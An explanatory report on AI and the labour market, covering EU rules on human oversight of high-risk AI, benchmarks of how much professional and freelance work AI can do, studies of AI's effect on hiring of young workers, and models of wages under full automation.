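The law can keep people in the loop even when firms would prefer to remove them. The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the main such rule in the European Union's AI Act. It covers high-risk systems, such as those that assess whether someone should get a loan. Once the Act's duties for these systems take effect, their makers will have to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces.

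Article 14 requires oversight that suits the system's risks and how independently it acts. It does not generally require a person to approve each decision, so a human on the loop may be enough. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing and border control.

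The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* explains that Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or other significant effects on them. There are exceptions if the person has expressly consented, the decision is necessary for a contract, or the law authorises it. In those cases the organisation must provide safeguards, which may include a right to have a person intervene. A firm that relies on an exception may therefore need staff only for cases in which someone asks for a human.

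A required reviewer is a formality if the decisions would be the same without one. Suppose a lender gives a loan officer 400 AI recommendations to review in an eight-hour day, which leaves her 72 seconds for each. If the AI is wrong in 2 per cent of cases and she approves everything, she lets through eight mistakes a day, and the lender could have made the same decisions without her. She might catch more mistakes if she had more time, information that does not come from the AI, and a manager who does not object when she disagrees with it.

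Regulators will find it hard to tell real oversight from a formality. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that there are no clear standards for judging whether oversight is effective or whether an overseer understands a system well enough. One possible test is to slip known mistakes into the loan officer's queue and count how many she catches. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses too much on the companies that make AI systems and does not adequately address design and working conditions as causes of automation bias. For example, even if the maker warned the loan officer against relying too much on its system, she would still have only 72 seconds per case.

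A lender might keep a loan officer even if AI can do her work, because the law requires a human or because someone has to answer for mistakes. Catalini and colleagues expect people who accept liability for AI's output to be among the well paid. Such an officer could keep her salary but have almost no say in who gets a loan.

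## How much human work can AI do now?

A firm can do without a person only if AI can do that person's work. Researchers test this by giving AI systems tasks that people have already done and comparing the results. In February 2026, the best system matched or beat professionals on 74 per cent of a set of office tasks. In July, the best system did so on about 16 per cent of a set of freelance projects. In both tests, the AI receives clear instructions and the necessary files, which many employees do not get.

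### How long a task can AI complete?

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. Each AI system then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. The system's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent chance of success. Its 80 per cent horizon is defined the same way and is shorter. When the AI succeeds, it is typically several times faster than a person.

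The curve has a simple form:

odds of success = (50 per cent horizon ÷ human time)^k

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and k sets how steeply they fall as tasks get longer. If k is 1, halving a task's length doubles the odds. A system with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours would then succeed on 80 per cent of four-hour tasks, but would reach 99 per cent only on tasks shorter than ten minutes. METR does not publish 99 per cent horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

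OpenAI's GPT-5 has a 50 per cent time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but its success rate varies widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A firm could safely give GPT-5 the tasks it always completes, if the firm could tell in advance which ones they were.

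According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the time horizon of AI systems, meaning the length of task (measured by how long it takes people) that they complete half the time, had doubled every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. METR now struggles to measure the best systems. Its original tasks took people 16 hours at most, and a system that completes nearly all of them fails too few for METR to estimate its horizon. In May 2026, when METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

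*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train AI to code by automatically checking whether the code works, but they have no such check for whether a research idea is worth pursuing.

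The exact horizons are less certain than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But if METR hired unusually fast or slow people, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Human time is also an imperfect guide to how hard a task is for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of two minutes and tasks of 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

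### Office tasks and freelance projects

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test from OpenAI, covers far more kinds of work, with tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied the work on which the tasks are modelled. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a possible customer. Experts compare the AI's version with a professional's and pick the better one or declare a tie.

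Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score in February 2026. It won 60 per cent of the comparisons and tied 14 per cent, on tasks that take a professional seven hours on average. But each task is a single exchange in which the AI gets the instructions and any files, then hands in its work. It doesn't have to find out what the customer really wants, or revise a quote when the customer complains about the price.

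OpenAI has since built a follow-up with longer assignments, GDPval v2. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra, launched on 17 November, scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor. But newer models do not always do better on such tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, runs its own version of GDPval. In September, it found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points lower than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, although the newer model was better overall. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means judges would prefer the older model's work about 56 per cent of the time. GPT-6 Astra took roughly half as many steps per task, which may explain its lower score.

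The Remote Labor Index is the benchmark that comes closest to paid work. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers completed for real clients, in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The median project took about 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale AI, which developed the index with the Center for AI Safety. A few large projects raise the mean to 29 hours and $600. Human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

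When the index came out in October 2025, the best AI system passed on 2.5 per cent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the latest results as 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 per cent (about 38 of the 240 projects) for Claude Fable 5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives a slightly higher top score of 16.1 per cent for July 2026.

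Some of the improvement may come from giving the AI more time and better tools. The first systems had an hour per project and little of the relevant software, while the latest had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI that criticised drafts until it approved them. But Brand and Burnham note that Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4 per cent even after the developers extended the time limit and added software, so better models probably account for much of the rise.

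Even with 15.8 per cent of its projects acceptable, the AI may not be cheaper than a freelancer. The testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project. If every attempt used the full amount, each acceptable project would cost about $950, compared with the $600 that clients paid on average. A firm would also have to pay someone to find out which projects were acceptable. Many attempts will have cost less than the limit, though, and a firm could give the AI only the kinds of project it does well.

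It can be hard to tell which projects are acceptable. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered a polished picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. A reviewer would notice this only by opening the model. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to check such work and calibrated it on older systems. The judge passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as human judges did. It still ranked the systems in roughly the right order, so it could be useful for comparing them.

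Brand and Burnham attributed the low scores on the index partly to the length of the projects, but in later results the AI systems were no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken people longer. They could do some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly. A time horizon measured on software therefore can't be applied to freelance work in general.

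### Why a high score does not mean a job can be automated

In the bathroom project, the AI received a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements. Somebody had already visited the building, measured the rooms and worked out what the client wanted. An architect would also notice damp in a wall, persuade the client that the bath won't fit, and deal with the builder when the pipes aren't where they were expected. Even an AI that drew a perfect floor plan could leave most of that work to a person.

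Much human work depends on context that the instructions leave out. METR uses a new employee or outside contractor as the point of comparison for its tasks, because someone who already knows the project would be faster. *APEX-Agents*, a test of work in banking, consulting and corporate law that Brand and Burnham also reviewed, requires AI to search through files that include half-finished and unrelated projects. Its tasks take experts about two hours, yet the top score in February was 30 per cent. The developers deliberately made the tasks hard for AI, so the messy files explain only some of the difference from GDPval scores.

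Reliability matters more when a project has many steps. If an AI has an 80 per cent chance of getting each of ten steps right, it has only an 11 per cent chance of getting them all right, unless something catches the errors along the way. A good employee notices when an earlier step has gone wrong and goes back to it, and AI can increasingly do this too. On an Artificial Analysis test that imitates projects lasting several weeks, with thousands of files, GPT-6 Astra scored about 90 Elo points higher than its predecessor, even though it did worse on the shorter GDPval tasks.

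None of these tests includes physical work. GDPval covers only occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer, and the Remote Labor Index covers only work that freelancers can deliver online. The tests also don't measure responsibility. Like the loan officer described earlier, an architect may stay employed because someone has to answer for an unsafe design.

Brand and Burnham conclude that very high scores would change these jobs without eliminating them. People would spend less time producing work and more time planning it, delegating it to AI and checking the results. As with review, a firm would pay people to do this only while it was worth the cost.

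Figures from inside AI companies support the view that tests overstate what AI can do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time only on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Projections from METR's chart are 33 times higher for OpenAI and 41 times higher for Google. Part of the gap arises because METR bases its task times on people it hires, and an expert who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference would still leave a gap of three or four times. The gap may also reflect researchers giving AI their hardest or vaguest problems, although Naam tries to adjust for this in the OpenAI figure.

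### How many firms use AI, and what do they get from it?

Goldman Sachs estimated on 1 December 2026, using Census Bureau survey data, that a quarter of US business establishments use AI (IBTimes UK, *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs*, 2026). The Census Bureau widened its question in November 2025 to cover AI in any business function, so earlier figures are not directly comparable. In the estimate, an office that uses AI to tidy up emails counts the same as one that has AI do its accounts.

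Individuals have taken up AI faster than firms. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that close to 53 per cent of the population adopted generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, within three years of its mass-market launch. The personal computer and the internet spread more slowly. A person can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, but a firm has to arrange integration and review first.

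Heavy use of AI doesn't guarantee more output. The software company that He and colleagues followed roughly tripled its pull requests, but customers pay for programs that work better, however many changes go into them. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct, and that more research activity doesn't prove that science is progressing faster.

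AI research offers some evidence of a real gain. Naam reports that METR found Anthropic's internal index of AI capability rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR judged that AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the acceleration, but the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that higher spending and other inputs could explain much of it. Anthropic made METR redact some of the evidence, so it is hard for outsiders to settle the disagreement.

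### How fast could AI take over more work?

Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace about 9 per cent of US workers over ten years, up from its earlier estimate of 6 to 7 per cent. That is some 15 million people, or an average of about 1.5 million a year. The figure counts people who leave their existing jobs, many of whom would find others, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Labor Disruption* (2026). The forecast assumes that adoption is gradual and that AI eventually raises productivity by 15 per cent.

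*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, described much faster progress. By Naam's account, it predicted that by late 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027 tasks that take more than a year. The group has since revised its forecasts. The scenario concerned software tasks like METR's, so even if it had been right, firms would still have needed time to reorganise other kinds of work.

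If AI improved at the same rate on tests and in real work, with one doubling every four months, real work would be only 20 months behind, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because the length of task that AI completes reliably at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the projections imply. But four months is a short period, and OpenAI also reports that success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 per cent between March and October. AI may be getting better at long tasks faster than it is becoming dependable on short ones, and a firm needs dependable AI if it wants to stop having people review the work.

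The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the models' weakness on open-ended tasks did not surprise him. He is a leading proponent of the view that AI is a "normal technology" that will spread over decades, as electricity did, because organisations, laws and habits change slowly whatever the technology can do. The low share of firms using AI fits this view better than the rapid take-up by individuals does. The view would be weaker if AI could do the reorganising itself, or if new firms with hardly any staff could take customers from slow-changing older ones.

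Workers may get some warning before AI can do their work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) used over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers to measure how well AI performed more than 6,000 text-based tasks. They found that AI had mostly improved steadily across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. Job losses could still come in bursts. Goldman Sachs warns that firms short of customers may automate faster to cut costs, so a recession could bring forward losses that would otherwise have taken years.

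## Has AI displaced workers so far?

AI has not yet caused job losses large enough to show up in total employment. US businesses used slightly more hours of human work in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. But since 2023, employers in several rich countries have hired fewer people for office jobs that AI can partly do. Some of that decline is probably displacement by AI, in the form of lost job openings. Researchers disagree about how much, because interest rates, remote work and the end of the pandemic changed hiring in the same years.

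Nobody can observe how many people employers would have hired if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT in November 2022. Most studies therefore compare how employment changed after the release in occupations with high and low exposure to AI, a method economists call difference-in-differences. Suppose the number of accountants falls by 5 per cent while the number of plumbers rises by 5 per cent. If the two numbers had moved together before the release, and nothing else affected the two occupations differently, AI could explain the gap of 10 percentage points. But the method measures only how the two groups did relative to each other. If some accountants retrained as plumbers, the gap would include them twice, as a loss in one occupation and a gain in the other.

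### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The most detailed US evidence comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records to follow a fixed set of firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent after ChatGPT's release, and by about 4 per cent even in the most exposed group.

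Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others, up from a gap of 15 per cent in July 2025. Almost half of the 19 per cent gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that 19 per cent of young workers lost their jobs. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

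The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Since 2022, young workers have become less likely to quit or lose their jobs, and the drop was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed.

The decline also depends on how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on conversations with Claude to estimate how often people in each occupation hand tasks over to the AI and how often they use it to help with their own work. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where handing tasks over was common. There was no similar decline where people often used Claude for help, and workers over 40 did slightly better there than in other occupations. This is some of the best evidence that AI is part of the cause, since there is no obvious reason why interest rates or remote work would produce the same pattern.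 Recent graduates may be more affected than older workers because AI can replace textbook knowledge more easily than what people learn on the job.

In ADP's figures, base pay has hardly diverged between occupations more and less exposed to AI. The IMF economist Divya Kirti likewise found no clear effect of AI on wages, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. In the simple wage model, a fall in demand for young workers would also lower their pay. But employers are often slow to change wages, and ADP's figures leave out bonuses, overtime and shares, which employers might cut first.

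### What else could explain the gap?

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates for the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by comparing occupations that are about equally sensitive to interest rates. The most sensitive occupations, such as those in construction, tend to have low exposure to AI. Accounting for this sensitivity barely changed the result, and young people's employment still grew about 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed. However, the test may miss some of the effect of higher rates on office jobs, because its measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods.

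Remote work is another possible explanation. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) found that the link between AI exposure and employment was much weaker after accounting for working from home. New recruits learn partly by sitting near experienced colleagues, so a firm whose staff work from home may gain less by hiring a beginner. AI can partly do many of the jobs that people can do from home, so it is easy to mistake one effect for the other.

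Remote work explains much less in the ADP data, where accounting for it reduces the 18-point gap to about 15 points. Young people's employment also grew more slowly in exposed occupations that people cannot easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and still found that firms hired a smaller share of young people in exposed occupations.

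The disagreement therefore probably comes from the data. Lambert and Schindler used job advertisements and online professional profiles, and classified workers by the seniority of their role. ADP's payroll data instead record age, which can differ from seniority because a 40-year-old who changes career can hold a junior role. Remote work and AI may also reinforce each other, since earlier research suggests firms that moved to remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI.

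Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap halves to about 9 points. This smaller figure is the better estimate if young graduates have had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI, such as the pandemic disrupting their studies. But if AI is good at the kind of work that universities prepare people for, adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect, and the larger figure is better. After adjusting for education, interest rates and remote work, the gap is 8 points, with a margin of error that runs from no gap to about 19 points.

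The gap might also be a return to normal after the pandemic. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, when many office workers could work from home. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall undid the pandemic gain, which was roughly gone by November 2022. A return to normal should have ended there, but the decline continued for more than three years. Some of this later decline may still be the continuation of a trend that began before ChatGPT. A 2026 paper by Frank and colleagues is titled *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*.

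ADP's clients may not be typical either. The American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey, shows a gap of only about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 13 points in the ADP data. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They disagree about education, health and public administration. In the survey, young people's employment in that sector grew far more in exposed occupations than in others, while in the ADP data it grew less.

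Young people whom ADP's clients did not hire may therefore have found similar work elsewhere, perhaps in schools, hospitals or public offices. Someone who wanted to work in a bank would still have been displaced, but the economy as a whole would have lost fewer jobs than the 19 per cent gap suggests. In 2024 the Census Bureau also changed how it weights the survey, which could explain part of the difference. Tucker (2026), at the Census Bureau, separately analysed US government records and found changes in the same direction as in the ADP data, by age and by industry.

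### What job advertisements show

Job advertisements show changes in demand for workers before employment figures do. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper *How Is Labor Demand Changing as AI Improves?* uses more than 700 million online advertisements from 110 economies. According to SunStar's *IMF: AI shifts jobs, raises demand for new skills*, demand for workers in occupations highly exposed to AI fell by about 6 per cent on average relative to less exposed ones, and by nearly 10 per cent towards the end of the period studied. The fall was about 9.5 per cent in exposed occupations where AI has little scope to assist workers, and 4.7 per cent where it has more. It was largest in advanced economies, and the IMF found no statistically significant effect in low-income ones.

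The fall largely stopped growing once AI could complete tasks that take a person about an hour, even though AI kept improving. The IMF's October 2026 outlook for Asia found the same in 40 million job advertisements from 19 economies, with data up to April 2026. The outlook compared jobs within the same economy, industry and month, and accounted for remote work, according to The Indian Express' *IMF data shows hiring trends across Asia fell 10% in AI-exposed roles*. Demand for more exposed and less exposed jobs had moved together before ChatGPT.

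New demand may explain why the fall levelled off. About 6 per cent of the Asian firms ask for AI skills, such as building AI agents, and their demand for workers is growing faster than other firms', even in exposed occupations. But firms that are already growing may also be better able to afford to experiment with AI, so the skills may not be the reason for the extra hiring.

*Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI* (Liu, Wang and Yu, 2025), a World Bank study of US job advertisements, compared occupations that were similarly exposed to generative AI but differed in how easily it could replace the worker. Advertisements for the more replaceable occupations fell by an average of 12 per cent relative to the others. The study found that the effect grew from 6 per cent in the first year after ChatGPT's release to 18 per cent by the third, and so did not show the same levelling off.

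Differences in country and method partly explain why the World Bank study's figure is larger, but not why it kept growing. The study looks at the United States, an advanced economy, and the IMF also found larger effects in advanced economies. It also singles out occupations in which AI is more likely to replace people than to help them.

The IMF's result is easier to reconcile with the ADP payrolls. A single, lasting cut in hiring makes employment fall for years, because each year's missing recruits add to those of the year before. Suppose a firm employs 100 young people, and each year 30 leave and 30 join. If it cuts hiring by 10 per cent, to 27 a year, and 30 per cent of its young staff still leave each year, it will have 97 after one year, about 95 after two and about 93 after three, and the number will keep falling towards 90. The widening gap in the ADP data therefore does not show that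 AI is reducing hiring more each year. But a 10 per cent fall in hiring could not by itself produce a 19 per cent gap, so young Americans in exposed occupations must have faced a larger fall, or something else must also have affected them.

### Do young workers suffer most?

In France, experienced workers seem to face the same decline as beginners. The credit insurer Coface and the Observatory for Threatened and Emerging Jobs publish an indicator, AI-LERT, based on vacancies that employers register with the public employment service, France Travail. It compares occupations within the same sector, before and after ChatGPT's release. IT-Online reports that by the third quarter of 2026, vacancies had grown 12.4 per cent less since 2022 for every additional 10 percentage points in the share of an occupation's work that AI could automate. The same method gives 10.8 per cent for Germany and 10.2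 per cent for Sweden.

The link between exposure and vacancies first appeared in the third quarter of 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and has since strengthened. The figure was 14 per cent for jobs requiring less than a year's experience, 19.4 per cent for one to two years, 14.1 per cent for two to four, and 16 per cent for more than four. These differences are not statistically significant. The ADP data, by contrast, show a large gap for workers aged 22 to 25 and none of similar size for older workers.

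Both results could be true, because vacancies measure hiring and payrolls measure who has a job. Most experienced workers already have one and can keep it when their employer stops recruiting, although they would find it harder to change jobs. People leaving university need a firm to hire them. If employers halved recruitment at every level, employment would therefore fall much faster among young people than among people over 40, even though AI had reduced demand for both equally.

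The general slowdown in the US labour market, where employers have both hired and dismissed fewer people since 2022, adds to this effect. The slowdown hurts young people most, and people who enter exposed occupations tend to start work later because they are more likely to need a degree. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that firms cut hiring of young people in exposed occupations by more than this would explain. They also find a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree.

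The evidence from job advertisements conflicts even within France. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) found no clear relationship between AI exposure and growth in French job postings. It used online postings collected by the data company Lightcast instead of vacancies registered with France Travail. It also grouped occupations from across the economy by exposure, while AI-LERT compares them within sectors. If AI-exposed occupations are concentrated in fast-growing sectors, an economy-wide comparison could hide that they are falling behind other occupations in those sectors. It is hard to tell whether this explains the conflicting results without a study that applies both methods to the same advertisements.

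French hiring records support AI-LERT's findings, at least for young people. The Banque de France followed people who started or left permanent jobs between January 2019 and March 2026. According to Libnanews' *IA in France*, hiring of 21- to 29-year-olds was about 28 per cent below its November 2022 level in the most exposed occupations and 8 per cent below it in the least exposed. The number of people leaving permanent contracts also fell. A survey of employers cannot establish whether AI was the cause, because it measured their use of AI in early 2026, after the difference in hiring began.

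Employers in the European Union have shifted towards practical trades. Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, reports that the share of online vacancies in vocational occupations fell from above 36 per cent in 2019 to below 33 per cent in mid-2022, then recovered to above 36 per cent by early 2025. Demand for several office jobs highly exposed to AI weakened over the same period. A recovery in construction and manufacturing after the pandemic could have caused part of the shift.

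### What happens at firms that use AI?

An occupation can be highly exposed to AI even if few of its employers use it, so a more direct approach is to compare firms that have adopted AI with firms that have not. But adopters differ from other firms in many ways. A successful company may buy AI and hire more people because it has money to spend, while a struggling one may buy AI because it already plans to cut staff.

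Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, try to avoid this problem by studying the foreign affiliates of companies that adopt AI. A bank's head office in New York may adopt AI for reasons that have little to do with how business is going at its Lisbon branch. If the branch then changes whom it employs, and similar branches of other banks do not, AI is a more likely cause. The study uses 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records from 41 countries, and identifies adopters by their advertisements for jobs that involve using generative AI.

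The share of junior staff fell at affiliates of companies that adopted AI, mainly because the affiliates added senior staff. For instance, if an office with 40 juniors and 60 seniors adds seven seniors, its junior share falls from 40 to about 37 per cent even though no juniors leave. Total employment at the affiliates may even have grown slightly. In this study, AI seems to have made experienced staff more valuable without yet displacing many juniors. The method misses the many firms that use AI without mentioning it in advertisements, and a parent company that is doing well may help its affiliates grow in ways unrelated to AI.

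Danish records show even less change. Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) linked two surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official data on their earnings and hours. It compared workers at the many firms that had encouraged chatbot use with workers at other firms to look for an effect of AI itself. It found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and ruled out average effects larger than about 1 per cent. Chatbots saved users only about 3 per cent of their time, which helps explain why so little changed.

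The surveys were done in late 2023 and 2024, before companies had AI agents that could do long tasks on their own. The Danish result is therefore strong evidence about how early chatbots affected people who used them at work, but weak evidence about the effects of AI in 2026. It also concerns earnings and hours, which may not change for existing staff even when their employer stops replacing people who leave.

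Regional evidence is closer to the US payroll results. In the ADP data, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19 per cent in the states where people use Claude most, and the decline was smallest where they use it least. The IMF's *New Skills and AI Are Reshaping the Future of Work* (2026) reports that employment in occupations vulnerable to AI was 3.6 per cent lower after five years in regions with high demand for AI skills than in those with less demand. However, regions with high demand also differ in many other ways, for example because technology companies tend to cluster in a few cities.

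AI also reduced demand for some work before chatbots. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) measured how exposed workers' tasks were to AI and machine learning between 2010 and 2023, and found that employers later wanted less labour for the more exposed tasks. But lower demand for a task does not have to mean fewer jobs, as with bank tellers after cash machines arrived.

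### What layoff counts can show

Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a US firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts that employers announce and the reasons they give. It counted 142,393 cuts that employers attributed to AI from January to November 2026. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 announced AI layoffs since May 2023. The two counts probably overlap, so they can't be added together.

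These numbers are small for an economy the size of the United States. The cuts in the Challenger count come to less than 0.1 per cent of US workers, and to about a tenth of the 1.5 million workers a year that Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace over the next decade. The monthly figures also vary widely. Employers attributed 1,265 cuts to AI in October and 20,992 in November, almost 17 times as many. The increase probably reflects a few large announcements rather than a sudden improvement in AI's ability to replace workers.

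An employer that blames AI for job cuts can mean several things. A bank might dismiss 500 clerks because AI now processes their forms, which is displacement in the ordinary sense. Or it might dismiss them because it expects AI to process the forms next year. A technology company might cut staff to pay for AI data centres, even though AI hasn't taken over anyone's work. All three would appear in the count as job cuts due to AI.

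Employers also have reasons to give a false explanation. A company that hired too many people during the pandemic, or whose sales are falling, looks better to investors if it says AI has made it more efficient. Another company may replace people with AI but call the cuts a reorganisation to avoid bad publicity or a dispute with its union. The count could therefore be too high or too low.

One way to check the claim is to look at output. If a company dismisses a fifth of its support agents and answers as many customers as before without new staff or contractors, something has made the remaining agents more productive. If it answers fewer customers, weak demand is a likelier reason for the cuts. According to La Gazette France's *IA: dans les métiers les plus exposés*, data compiled by AI-LERT's economists show that US white-collar employment has grown more slowly since late 2022, while the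 value those jobs produce has grown faster. This would fit with AI saving labour, but firms that had hired too many people could also have cut back without losing much output.

Hyman and colleagues studied claims for unemployment benefit in California, which do not depend on what employers say about AI. They found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed occupations. In the ADP results, by contrast, exposed workers were no more likely to leave their jobs. The difference may be partly due to California's unusually large technology industry. A fall in resignations could also hide a rise in layoffs in data that count both as departures.

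Layoff counts leave out the people whom firms never hired. Aurélien Duthoit and Axelle Arquié, the economists behind AI-LERT, estimate that France has over 100,000 fewer vacancies a year in occupation groups exposed to AI than trends in their sectors would suggest. That is not much less than the number of AI layoffs that US employers announced in 11 months, though the two figures measure different things. An employer may advertise the same job twice or withdraw an advertisement without filling the job, and the French estimate does not separate AI from other causes.

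Arquié thinks European firms are still unsure how to use AI and so have not yet dismissed many people. Like Goldman Sachs, she expects firms to automate faster in a recession. If she is right, layoffs could rise quickly, because managers' hesitation, as well as the limits of the technology, has kept them low.

### How many jobs could be missing?

Young workers could have a serious problem even while total employment grows. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of workers in the ADP data, and about 57 per cent of them were in the two most exposed groups of occupations in November 2022. In a workforce of 1,000, that is at most 57 people. By June 2026 that number would have fallen to about 51, but it would have risen to about 63 if employment in these occupations had kept pace with that of other young workers. The difference is about 12 jobs, or 1.2 per cent of the original workforce,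 while total employment rose by about 60 jobs over the same period.

Those 12 jobs are a generous upper estimate of how many young people's jobs AI has displaced at these firms. If the smaller figure, which allows for education, is right, the number is closer to six, and some of those may have other causes. Some of the young people will also have found similar work elsewhere. France's treasury, the Direction générale du Trésor (2026), likewise judges that AI's effect on total employment is relatively small for now.

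Together, the studies show that demand for new staff in exposed office jobs has weakened since 2023 in the United States and several European and Asian countries, without widespread layoffs. AI is probably one cause, because the decline is largest where AI is more likely to replace people than to help them, but no study has isolated how much of the decline is due to AI. The evidence that beginners suffer most is strong for employment in the United States and weaker for hiring elsewhere. Existing workers have mostly kept their jobs and pay, so AI has so far reduced entry into exposed occupations more than it has caused job losses in them.

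## What happens to wages if AI can do all work?

If AI could do all work, workers' share of national income would probably fall towards zero, but their wages might not fall. A wage depends on what one more worker adds to output, while workers' share is their total pay as a fraction of everything the economy produces. If machines made the economy a hundred times larger and each worker still added as much as before, wages would stay the same but workers' share would almost disappear.

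Every economy so far has needed human labour, so economists study this question with models instead of data. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) cites five studies that predict a steep fall in the labour share as AI takes over all work. Economists disagree more about wages. Their predictions depend on how fast capital grows, whether people and AI compete for scarce inputs such as land, and which economy they use as the comparison.

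### An economy that runs on compute

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AGI exists and that the economy's total compute keeps growing without limit. He defines AGI as AI that can do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute. All work could then be automated, but some might take so much compute that firms would rather employ a person.

In the model, computers also do physical work by controlling machines, and Restrepo counts the energy this takes as part of compute. He accepts that patients value a therapist's human touch, but he assumes that enough compute could make up for its absence, for example by providing an AI therapist that knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour.

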